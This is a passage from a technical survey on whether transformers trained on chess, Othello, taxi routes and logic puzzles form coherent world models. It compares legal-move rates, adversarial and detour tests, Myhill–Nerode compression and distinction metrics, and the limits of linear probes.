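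Most failure rates in the table are much higher, but this comparison is unfair when the opponent searches. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent examines the network's reply to each. Over 25 turns, the opponent examines some 750 positions, although only 25 occur in the game. Suppose the Lichess network with the next-move objective gave an illegal reply in 0.15% of all positions, its error rate on test games, and these positions were scattered at random. The chance of finding at least one of them among the 750 would be $1 - 0.9985^{750}$, or about 68%.

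The Illegal Move Oracle beat this network in only 38 to 39% of games, and beat the variant in the table in 48%. Rare errors spread evenly over all positions could explain these results. The network is still unsound, but these games do not show that it becomes less reliable in unfamiliar positions.

The random opponent is more informative here because it doesn't search. The next table compares games against it with what ordinary errors would produce. The expected figure assumes that the network makes half the moves after the opening and makes errors independently, at the same rate as in the test games.

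| Network | Average moves after the opening | Expected games with an illegal move (%) | Observed (%) | False endings (%) | All failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million, next-move | 106.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 67.3 |
| Random, 10 million, all-moves | 131.3 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 87.4 |
| Stockfish, next-move | 51.8 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| Stockfish, all-moves | 129.1 | 5.6 | 17.8 | 2.3 | 91.3 |
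| Lichess, next-move | 50.4 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Lichess, all-moves | 131.7 | 1.3 | 15.1 | 1.6 | 91.4 |

The networks trained on random games make an illegal move in about as many games as expected, which is reasonable because their training games also contained random moves. The networks trained on curated games do so in more games than expected. The gap is widest for the Lichess network with the all-moves objective, which makes an illegal move in 15.1% of games, against an expected 1.3%. This network has the highest legal-move rate on familiar games, but it loses much of its advantage when white plays moves that people would not.

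Illegal moves and false endings together account for far fewer failures than the last column shows. The remaining failures are most numerous where games run longest, so most of them are probably games that went past 150 moves, the maximum length in training. This would also explain why the networks with the all-moves objective have such high failure rates. They learned which moves are legal but not which are good, so their games against a random opponent don't end quickly. A network that has learned to predict strong moves presumably checkmates a random opponent early, so it has fewer moves in which to make a mistake.

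The total failure rate therefore makes the all-moves objective look worse than it is. Balogh and Jelasity found that, after training on 10 million random games, networks with the all-moves objective lasted an average of 81 moves against the Illegal Move Oracle, while those with the next-move objective lasted 51. They conclude that the all-moves objective is better for learning the rules.

### What kinds of mistakes the networks make

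Whether a false ending should count as a failure depends on the training games. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before checkmate or a draw under the rules, usually because a player resigned after a blunder. A network that predicts the end of the game at such a point is imitating its data. When white played the moves to which the Lichess network gave the highest probability, the network with the next-move objective failed in 28.7% of games. A false ending occurred in 21.2% of games, and an illegal move in only 3.0%.

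Resignations can't explain all the false endings, because the random datasets contain no resigned games. Against the Illegal Move Oracle, the network trained on 10 million random games with the next-move objective made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly predicted the end in 50.2%. It was also poor at recognising real endings. It predicted the end at the right point and nowhere else in 68% of games that ended in checkmate or stalemate, compared with 31% for the Lichess network with the same objective.

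Two types of illegal move were always common. In the first, the network chose a piece that had no legal move, for instance because other pieces blocked it or it could not help against a check. The second was a mixed category that included jumping over pieces, castling when the rules forbid it, and placing a king next to the enemy king. Networks trained on random games or with the all-moves objective mostly made errors with king moves. Networks trained to predict the next move in large curated datasets made more errors with pawns.

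If a network outputs a move from an empty square or a move of an opponent's piece, its information about the board must be wrong. The error is harder to diagnose when the network moves a blocked piece, because it could represent every piece's position correctly and still misapply the rule about blocking.

The results also hold when the network doesn't always make its top-ranked move. Chatbots normally choose at random among several likely tokens, and Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test with random choices among the top four moves. Against the Illegal Move Oracle, the failure rate of the Lichess network with the next-move objective rose from between 38 and 39% to 65%, although this opponent is designed for a network that always plays its top-ranked move.

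### Random openings

The Lichess network with the next-move objective does better than almost all the others, and Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because of the kind of game it was playing. It predicts strong moves, so it concentrates its probability on a few continuations and tends to lead the game back to positions that resemble human play. All the openings also came from its training data.

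To test this, they replaced the openings with 1,000 sequences of random legal moves that do not occur in the training set. They did this for openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves, counting both players' moves. The table shows the percentage of games in which the network failed.

| Opponent | Opening from training games | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal Move Oracle | 38 to 39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
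| Random legal moves | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Network's own preferred moves for white | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |

The rise against the random opponent is the clearest sign of brittleness, since this opponent makes no attempt to find the network's weak points. Suppose that the network still had between 25 and 40 moves to make after 60 random ones. A failure in half of all games then means that it went wrong on about 2 to 3% of its moves, compared with 0.15% illegal moves on ordinary test games. (The 2 to 3% includes false endings, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing.)

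The random openings lead to a different kind of position. They are also longer than the ten-move openings from training games, but length can't be the main reason for the difference in results, because 99.85% of the network's moves are legal in unseen games like those in the Lichess dataset, which last 70 moves on average.

When white makes the moves that the network prefers, the failure rate rises much less and even falls after the shortest random opening. This fits the idea that the network fails less often once the game returns to familiar kinds of play. However, false endings caused most of the failures in this pairing when the openings came from training games, and random openings may lead to fewer false endings. Balogh and Jelasity do not break down the failures after random openings by type.

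Balogh and Jelasity also ran the test on the Lichess network trained with a joint probe, from which the board can be read almost perfectly on ordinary test games. After 60 random moves, this network failed in 79.7% of games against the Illegal Move Oracle and 34.3% against the random opponent, compared with 86.4% and 49.5% for the network without a joint probe. Joint training therefore seems to have made the network somewhat more reliable from unfamiliar openings, although their conclusion that it has a negligible effect on soundness is fair for familiar ones. The comparison uses only one pair of networks, so it can't show how much of the difference would remain if they were retrained from other random starting weights.

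Balogh and Jelasity also did not test the networks trained on Stockfish games with random openings, or the networks trained on random games with human openings. Their experiment shows that a network trained on human games becomes less reliable in random positions, but not whether training on random games makes a network more reliable in unfamiliar positions generally or just makes random positions familiar.

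### Games longer than any in training

Many of the 24 networks also failed abruptly once a game went past 150 moves. The effect was strongest for the networks trained on large datasets with the all-moves objective, which had been among the most reliable up to that point. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract record of the board that is independent of game length. The rules of chess are the same at move 151, so a network that relied only on the board should not behave differently there.

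But the collapse may have a simpler cause in how the networks mark each token's place in the sequence. They use the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token there. A chess move takes two tokens, or three if a pawn is promoted, so a game of 150 moves fills about 300 positions. The vectors for later positions have had almost no training, so they may disrupt the network's calculations in longer games, however well it tracks the board in shorter ones.

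Balogh and Jelasity provide some evidence for this explanation. They trained another 24 networks on the same datasets and objectives with LLaMA's architecture, which marks positions by rotating activation vectors through fixed angles instead of training a separate vector for each one. Some of these networks, especially those with the all-moves objective, kept making legal moves beyond move 150. They still showed a marked change around that length, so the position vectors are probably not the whole explanation.

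The LLaMA networks were less sound overall, and most of their errors came before move 150. With the next-move objective, the Lichess LLaMA network failed in 65.9% of games against the Illegal Move Oracle and 22.9% against the random opponent, about twice the rates of its GPT-2 counterpart. The weaknesses that the opponents exploit therefore do not depend on one way of encoding positions in the move sequence.

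The usual measurements, probe accuracy and legal-move rate, came from test games no longer than the training games, so a user could not have predicted from them that the network would break down at a particular move number. For forecasting behaviour, this limitation matters more than the cause of the collapse.

### A network that receives the board as input

A network that reads a list of moves has to work out the board and also apply the rules to it. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested only how well a network applies the rules. Their 270-million-parameter network receives the current position as a FEN string, a standard line of text that records the contents of every square, whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. It gives a probability to every possible move, and no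 filter prevents it from choosing an illegal one.

The training data came from about 528 million positions in human games on Lichess, each paired with the move that Stockfish rated best. Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion. In these, a player has more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Any such board is therefore new to the network.

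They then tested it on these boards and on several other unfamiliar sets. In Chess960, a recognised chess variant, the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, with the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. Another set shuffles the back rank without these restrictions. On the most extreme boards, white has two to four rooks and up to 15 knights. The table shows how often the network's move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's first choice.

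| Boards | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Familiar positions from games | 100 | 56.3 |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45 | 22.7 |
| Starting positions in any order | 97.0 | 22.8 |
| Many rooks and knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

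Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network has learned rules that it can apply well beyond its training data. The results for promoted pieces support this conclusion. The training data contained no boards with three queens, but the network made a legal move on more than 97% of such boards.

The starting positions are weaker evidence because the pawns stand where they always do, so the usual two-square advance of the king's pawn is legal however the other pieces are arranged. A network that played this move every time would score 100%, so 96 to 97% is not impressive.

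Move quality declined much more than legality did on most of the unfamiliar sets. Part of the drop comes from how Mészáros and colleagues measured it. A puzzle usually has one good move, but a starting position has several, and the network gets no credit for a good move that differs from Stockfish's. Counting any of Stockfish's ten best moves as a match raises the score on Chess960 starting positions to 88.8%. But this measure is too generous, because neither Stockfish nor the network ever advances a pawn by a single square there. That leaves only 12 moves, so picking one at random would match about 83% of the time. On boards with extra pieces, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 43% of the time, and on the boards with many knights only 14%.

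Results in whole games were similar. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, with legal-move rates of 99.92% and 99.36%. It also played Horde, a variant in which white has 36 pawns and no king, and black wins by capturing all of them. It came last, behind five versions of an engine that supports Horde, although 95.96% of its moves were legal.

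The two studies disagree much less about the size of the problem than their headline figures suggest, because the legal-move rate of about 96% is per move and the failure rate of 86% is per game. At 95.96% per move and with independent errors, a network would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in only 19% of games. By the rough estimate above, the Lichess network of Balogh and Jelasity went wrong on about 2 to 3% of its moves after 60 random ones. The network that receives the board made illegal moves on 2 to 4% of most unfamiliar boards.

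The network of Mészáros and colleagues never has to track the board, because each input states it in full. It doesn't see earlier moves, so it can't tell when a position is occurring for the third time, which allows a draw. Its results support the same conclusion as those from the edited Othello boards and have the same limit. Both concern how a network applies the rules once it has the right board, not how well it tracks the board.

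Comparing the two studies doesn't show whether board tracking explains the difference in error rates, because the network that receives the board also has three times as many parameters and learned from Stockfish's choices instead of complete games. An experiment on this question would need two networks of the same size, trained on the same games, with only one receiving the board as input.

### General language models on strange chess positions

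Tests of general language models show some of the same weaknesses, though without using probes. *Tracking World States with Language Models* compares the legal moves in the position a model predicts with those in the real position, and finds that models fail to keep an accurate state over long sequences. Tracking a state this way is closer to the task of the networks that read move lists.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) instead gave language models 500 chess positions that break the rules, for example by allowing castling when the king or rook is on the wrong square. It instructed them to report such positions as illegal and not to evaluate them. Individual models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of the positions. Recognising an impossible position is a different skill from making a legal move in a strange but possible one, so a low score here does not imply that a model plays illegal moves.

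*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) asked models for moves in positions where the pieces had been placed at random. The only restriction was that the player who had just moved could not be in check. The player to move was in check in 54% of these positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check has few legal moves, because each must end the attack on the king. In random positions with check, the share of illegal moves ranged from 21.9% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning to 99.3% for GPT-3.5. In those without check, it ranged from 0.9% to 87.8%.

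Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of illegal moves in random positions came from positions with check. The same model would therefore look considerably more reliable on a test set with fewer such positions.

The networks built for chess also had trouble with king safety. On the puzzles with promoted pieces, the network of Mészáros and colleagues made four illegal moves, all involving a pinned piece, one that may not move because it shields its king from attack. There were 342 puzzles with a pinned piece, so the network handled nearly all of them correctly. Many of the networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested made most of their errors on king moves. To judge such moves, a network has to know how the moving piece travels and also check whether any enemy piece could attack the king afterwards.

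Check does not fully explain why general language models make more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. When the study excluded positions with check, GPT-4o still made illegal moves in 51.7% of the random positions, compared with 32.7% of positions that were only slightly unusual.

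## Does a network treat two histories that lead to the same state alike?

A legal-move rate measures one next move at a time. Vafa and colleagues instead test coherence by comparing the longer continuations that a network allows after two different histories. The comparison uses only the network's outputs, so its results do not depend on any probe.

### Equivalent histories on a small street grid

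The method assumes that the world is a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states and moves, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and move. An illegal move leads to a reject state, and every later move stays there.

A car starts in the north-west corner of a 3 × 3 grid of intersections, where the streets are one-way and run only east (E) or south (S). The histories ES and SE both bring it to the central intersection, so the legal continuations after either history are E, S, ES and SE.

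The histories E and S lead to different intersections. The car can legally move east or south from either one, so looking one move ahead doesn't distinguish them. Looking two moves ahead does, because the car that began with E can go south twice, while the car that began with S would leave the grid. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalises this. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

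Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of continuations that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at their last move. For the histories E and S, the boundary consists of SS, ESS and SES. It doesn't include SSE, which already becomes illegal from the second state at its second move.

### A network that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal history. A network that is nearly always right may not have come close to recovering it, and their version of Connect-4 shows why.

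The board has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. Two players take turns dropping discs until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A network that gives every column a probability of 1/7 after any history has no information about the board, yet any move it makes is legal when no column is full. Since a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, this is true of $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3%, of states.

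The missing information matters only in longer continuations. For one pair of boards with the same legal next moves, the shortest continuation that is legal from only one of them has four moves. About $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ 29-move continuations are legal from both.

### Compression and distinction, worked on the grid

A network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in the continuation a probability above a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues usually set at 1%. Suppose a network trained on the street grid makes two mistakes. After SE it rejects S, although the car is at the centre and can go south. After SSE it accepts S, although the car is in the bottom row.

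The first score, compression precision, uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair scores 0 if the network accepts some continuation after the first history but not after the second, and 1 otherwise. Here the network accepts S after ES but not after SE, so this pair scores 0. The reported figure is an average over many states.

The two distinction scores use histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set that the network accepts after history $s$. $B^W$ is the true boundary between the states, and $B^m$ is the boundary calculated in the same way from what the network accepts. Then

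$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces. For the histories E and S, it accepts SS and ESS only after E, as it should, but it accepts SES after both, so recall is 2/3. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real. Its boundary consists of SS and ES, but ES is legal from both intersections, so precision is 1/2.

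A network needs to do well on both compression and distinction. The Connect-4 network that ignores the board treats all histories alike, so it would compress perfectly but have a distinction recall of 0.

Real networks accept too many continuations to list, so Vafa and colleagues test compression by sampling 30 complete continuations after the first history and checking whether the network accepts every move in them after the second. The pair fails if the network rejects any move.

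### Three networks trained on Manhattan taxi rides

The main experiment uses a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns in eight compass directions, followed by an end marker. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets and trained a network on each. The first contains the shortest path for each pickup and drop-off in real taxi rides. The second contains noisy shortest paths, computed after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic. The third contains random walks, which choose a random street at every intersection. On origins and destinations outside the training set, all three networks produced valid routes 96 to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained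 on shortest paths were the shortest.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next moves | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
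| Random walks | 91 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe is linear and reads the current intersection from the last layer. All three networks score above the untrained baseline of 0.10, so they have a readable state by the standard used for the board games. But their compression scores are poor. Even the random-walk network failed on half of the states, although it scored 100% when the test used single-move continuations.

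The practical test is to force detours. As the network produces a route, a program sometimes replaces the network's move with a random legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
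| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When each move had a 1% chance of being a detour, 69% of routes were valid, but this figure overstates how well the network handles detours. A shortest-path route has about 38 moves, so roughly two-thirds of routes ($0.99^{38}$, or 68%) contain no detour. Most routes with even one detour must therefore have failed. A probe accuracy of 0.91 on ordinary routes did not predict this failure.

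The probe did rank the random-walk network first, but its scores of 0.92 and 0.99 give little indication that the share of valid routes under detours ranges from 3% to 100%. Besides the kind of route they were trained on, the networks differ in size and amount of training data. The one trained on shortest paths has 89 million parameters and the other two have 1.5 billion, and the random-walk set contains about three times as many routes as the noisy one.

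Vafa and colleagues also tried detours that use the legal move the network gives the lowest probability. With a 75% chance of such a detour, the share of the random-walk network's routes that were valid fell to 51%. The tactic was less effective in chess, where Balogh and Jelasity found that it usually caused failures about as often as random moves did.

### Drawing the street map implied by the routes

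Vafa and colleagues made the errors visible by reconstructing a map from 6,400 routes produced by each network. Their program keeps every intersection in its true place and draws each real street that a route follows. When a route includes a turn that doesn't exist, the program adds a false street there. It ends this street at whichever intersection within half a mile keeps the rest of the route valid for longest.

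The map from the random-walk network contains many invented streets. Some point in a direction that contradicts their label or would have to pass over other streets. Changing the limits on the length and number of streets didn't remove the invented ones.

A network with a correct map that sometimes wrote down a wrong turn might produce the same picture, so Vafa and colleagues added a control. They changed the label of one turn in some valid routes, so that the share of invalid routes matched the network's. The map reconstructed from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the network's was.

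This rules out random slips, but the network could still have the right map and lose track of where the car is. After a changed label, the rest of the route still fits the real streets, so the program only has to add a short false street to the next intersection. A network that loses track of the car takes a turn that would be legal somewhere else and may continue from there, so the program has to add a false street to a more distant place. The reconstructed map would then be tangled even though the network's own map is correct.

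### Did the random-walk network have the right map after all?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that this is what happened. For each intersection, they averaged the same random-walk network's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall mean, which gives one direction per intersection. Matching new activations to the nearest average identified the current intersection 99.7% of the time at the best layer.

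They then tested whether the network uses these directions. In 200 scenes, they subtracted the direction of the car's real intersection and added the direction of another intersection next to the destination. The network chose the move that leads from the new intersection to the destination in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the directions of random intersections. A separate probe correctly predicted where each legal move would lead 89.2% of the time for starting intersections left out of its training. The network therefore seems to have a largely accurate map that includes the connections between intersections.

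Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both histories indicated the same, correct intersection, so a low compression score needs an explanation other than a failure to represent the current intersection.

The problems appeared later in the route. Another experiment kept 60 pairs of 12-move histories fixed and changed only the destination, so the continuations became longer and harder.

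| Distance to destination (moves) | Compression precision | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.817 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.400 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

The histories are the same in every row, and the location at the end of both was readable and correct in 99.8% of cases. A score that ranges from 0.167 to 1.000 under these conditions can't be measuring only whether the network recognises that the two histories meet. It mostly reflects how often the network goes wrong afterwards, usually when it has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Such situations are rare in its training data. The training routes began a median of 9 moves from their destination, and the routes behind the reconstructed maps began 32 moves away. (Vafa and colleagues did find similar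 maps when they drew origins and destinations from the training distribution, so distance is not the only cause.)

The reply is only a partial defence of the network. Two sets of activations can match the same intersection and still differ in ways that affect later moves. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct location after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under detours from 63% to 72%. Location errors therefore explain some of the failures, but many remained after the correction. It also makes little difference to a passenger whether the network took a wrong turn because its map was bad or because it lost its position on a good one.

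The defence also applies only to the random-walk network. The original conclusion that the map is incoherent still holds for the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths. In these networks, the averaging method identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections correctly on at least 90% of visits, and the street probe was right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively.

This casts doubt on ordinary probing, because Vafa and colleagues' linear probes had scored 0.91 and 0.92 on the same two networks. Beckmann and colleagues confirmed the gap on the shortest-path network, where a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time and the averaging method only 53.9%. A trained probe can find the combination of activations that best separates the intersections, even if the network doesn't organise its own computation around it.

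### Does better compression bring better detours?

Of the three original taxi networks, the one that scored best on compression also handled detours best, which Vafa and colleagues take as support for their metrics. But three networks is a small sample, and the pattern is less clear in later work on the same random-walk data.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained narrower networks for six passes over the data instead of one. They tried ordinary next-token training and two methods that predict several future tokens, MTP and JTP. Their own method, NextLat, also trains the main network so that a small helper network can predict the main network's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. This should encourage the main network to keep everything it needs in a compact state instead of looking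 up earlier moves.

| Training method | Compression precision | Valid routes (%) | Valid with 75% random detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 97.0 | 85 |
| MTP | 0.64 | 98.1 | 95 |
| JTP | 0.32 | 97.1 | 87 |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 98.7 | 95 |

Among networks that are all fairly good, the compression score hardly predicts which will perform well under detours. NextLat has the highest compression and ties for the best result under detours. But the JTP network has half the compression of the next-token network and performs at least as well under detours, while the MTP network has almost the same compression as the next-token network and performs much better.

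Even NextLat's advantage in compression is uncertain. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the released networks, the next-token network scored 0.52 and the NextLat network scored 0.56. The original random-walk network, which is much wider, also scored 0.52, but it succeeded on 63% of routes with unfavourable detours, compared with 78% for the next-token network.

Beckmann and colleagues also measured compression during one network's training. After 200 steps the score was 0.40, although only 1.8% of the network's routes stayed on real streets. The score is higher when the network continues two histories that lead to the same state in the same way, even if those continuations are illegal. It had fallen to zero by step 1,500 and ended at 0.48 once the network could navigate. The score therefore means little for a network that performs badly at its task.

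Methods that make a network treat different histories alike can also merge histories that should stay distinct. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear model on two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E, to predict two steps ahead as well as one. Because C and D both lead to E, this training also strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurs in the data. They call such links structural hallucinations.

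They reduce the problem by also training each prediction to match the activations the network later reaches. On artificial street graphs, routes with the same position and destination had final activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.22 after next-token training. This rose to 0.32 with four-token prediction and 0.38 when the activation matching was added. All three values are far below the 1 expected if the routes shared a single representation, though a network can use the same representation of the state and still keep other information about the route.

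### The two Othello networks and the seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also applied their metrics to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. In the detour test, a program replaced some of a network's moves with random legal ones.

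| Share of valid games at each chance of a detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The network trained on random games is the clearest positive case so far. Probes can recover the board from it, and the network uses that representation. It also treats different routes to the same board alike and keeps playing legally after detours. However, the detours consist of random moves, as did its training games, so they hardly take it out of distribution.

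The championship network's fall to 0.05 is close to what its usual error rate predicts. It normally makes illegal moves 5.17% of the time, so if its errors are independent and it makes about 54 of the 60 moves, it should complete only 6% of games legally. Its perfect score without detours is the unusual result, probably because the network follows its most familiar lines of play when left alone. With a 50% chance of a detour, the network makes only about 30 moves and should complete 20% of games at its usual error rate. It completed 1%, which suggests that it makes more errors in unfamiliar positions.

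Vafa and colleagues report that the two Othello networks perform similarly on the older measures. This is hard to reconcile with the original figures, in which the championship network made far more illegal moves and probes recovered its board state less accurately. In this pair, the network with the better probe score was also the more robust one.

The last application tested eight general language models of 2024 on a puzzle about seating three people in three chairs. Statements such as "A is in seat 1" narrow down the possible arrangements, and a state is the set of arrangements still possible. Most of the models solved fully specified puzzles well, and GPT-4 got every one right. The researchers then gave a model two different sets of statements that leave the same arrangements possible, and asked after each set whether a further statement was consistent with it. Compression scores ranged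 from 0.08 to 0.53, with GPT-4 at 0.21.

As with the taxi routes, a single disagreement fails the pair. The test used five further statements, so if disagreements are independent, a score of 0.21 means that GPT-4 gave the same verdict about 73% of the time. This is poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements, but much better than 0.21 suggests. Newer models have also long since replaced the ones tested.

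### How much depends on the threshold?

Language models give every token some probability, so the metrics need a threshold below which a move counts as rejected. Balogh and Jelasity object that this threshold is ad hoc. Vafa and colleagues tried several values and got these results for the random-walk network.

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
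| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They correctly conclude that the network's world model is incoherent at every threshold, since none gives a perfect result on all three scores. But the network looks close to coherent at 0.01% and far from it at 10%. The ranking of networks varies less, and the random-walk network had the best compression, or tied for it, under every rule they tried, including rules that accept a fixed number of top moves or a fixed share of the total probability.

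The choice matters more because the compression test is strict. Thirty continuations of 50 moves each contain 1,500 moves to check. If the checks were independent, a disagreement on one move in 2,000 would fail about half of all pairs. Some disagreements may also be trivial. A move with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure, although the network treats the two histories almost identically.

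### Should a network that plays to win accept bad moves?

The metrics count a low probability for a move as a prediction that the move is illegal. This is reasonable for a network trained on random games, but one trained on championship games also gives low probability to legal moves that good players avoid.

The problem affects the distinction scores most. A taxi network with a perfect map that always takes the shortest route would reject most legal continuations because they lead away from the destination, so its distinction recall would be low despite the perfect map. Its precision would also be lower, because it would take different routes from different places even where the same turns are legal. The recall scores of 0.20 and 0.24 for the two shortest-path networks are therefore weak evidence against their maps.

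Compression is a fairer test of these networks, since the best route from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the car got there. But even compression may not be a fair test for networks trained on human games, because two openings can reach the same board and still give different clues about the players. Karvonen's chess networks did learn to estimate skill from the moves. A network that predicts human play as well as possible should sometimes predict different continuations after two such openings, so the championship network's compression of 0.00 may partly reflect real differences between players.

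Detour tests avoid this difficulty because they count only the moves the network actually makes. A network that favours good moves is not penalised as long as those moves are legal. Balogh and Jelasity's search for illegal moves has the same advantage and needs no threshold. The detour results are therefore the most convincing evidence against the shortest-path and championship networks.

### Worlds without a finite automaton

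Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation. The restriction doesn't matter for board games or street maps, which have finitely many states, but it excludes some simple formal languages, such as brackets nested to any depth, because no finite set of states can record how many brackets are still open. Balogh and Jelasity's definition of soundness covers these languages, since it requires only a rule that lists the valid next moves after any history.

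Ordinary text has no such rule. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) argues that extending the Myhill–Nerode approach to automata with random transitions would not help with open-ended tasks, because these have no single correct answer. Two differently worded requests can mean the same thing and have several good replies, so different replies do not by themselves show that a model understood the requests differently.

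## Does the network act on the board that the probe reads?

A probe and a network compute separate outputs from the same activations, so an accurate probe does not show what the network's moves depend on. Evidence on whether they depend on the encoded board conflicts. Editing that board changed the moves of Othello and chess networks as expected, but Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extract have "no causal role" in the predictions of most of their chess networks.

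### What a high probe score leaves open

The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) is the usual source for the warning that probing finds correlations. Nanda and colleagues cite it to explain why they edit activations as well as read them.

A network can contain information that has no clear effect on its output. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which receives the current position as input. Linear probes found information about the squares the opponent would move to next. Cruz replaced the activations on those squares with activations from a slightly altered position and found no significant direct effect on the network's choice of move. The information may still affect the choice indirectly, in a way that this kind of replacement misses.

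A board that the network doesn't need for the current move may also be useful later. The activations at move 20 feed into the computations at every later move, so training can favour storing something at move 20 because it helps to predict move 30. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares the influence of the current prediction with that of later predictions in a six-layer Othello network. The current prediction's relative influence generally shrank as the game went on, although the results were noisy. The board was much less readable in a network trained "myopically", so that activations served only the prediction at their own position. That network also learned the game less well, which may explain part of the difference.

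Another worry is that an expressive probe can learn the task itself, a warning that *How High Is 0.6?* credits to Hewitt and Liang (2019). Their remedy is a control task, which replaces the true labels with arbitrary ones. In Othello, one could assign a random colour to each of the 60 possible last moves and train a probe to predict it. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode these colours, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Only the probe's improvement on the real task over the control task counts as evidence about the network.

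The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still applies this caution to the first Othello probes, which were nonlinear. The later linear probes largely avoid this problem because a weighted sum of activations can't replay a game of Othello.

### Probes outside their own training data

A probe learns from examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs even where the network does not. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a language model's answers from its activations. They scored each probe on how well it picked out the bad answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on tasks with short answers.

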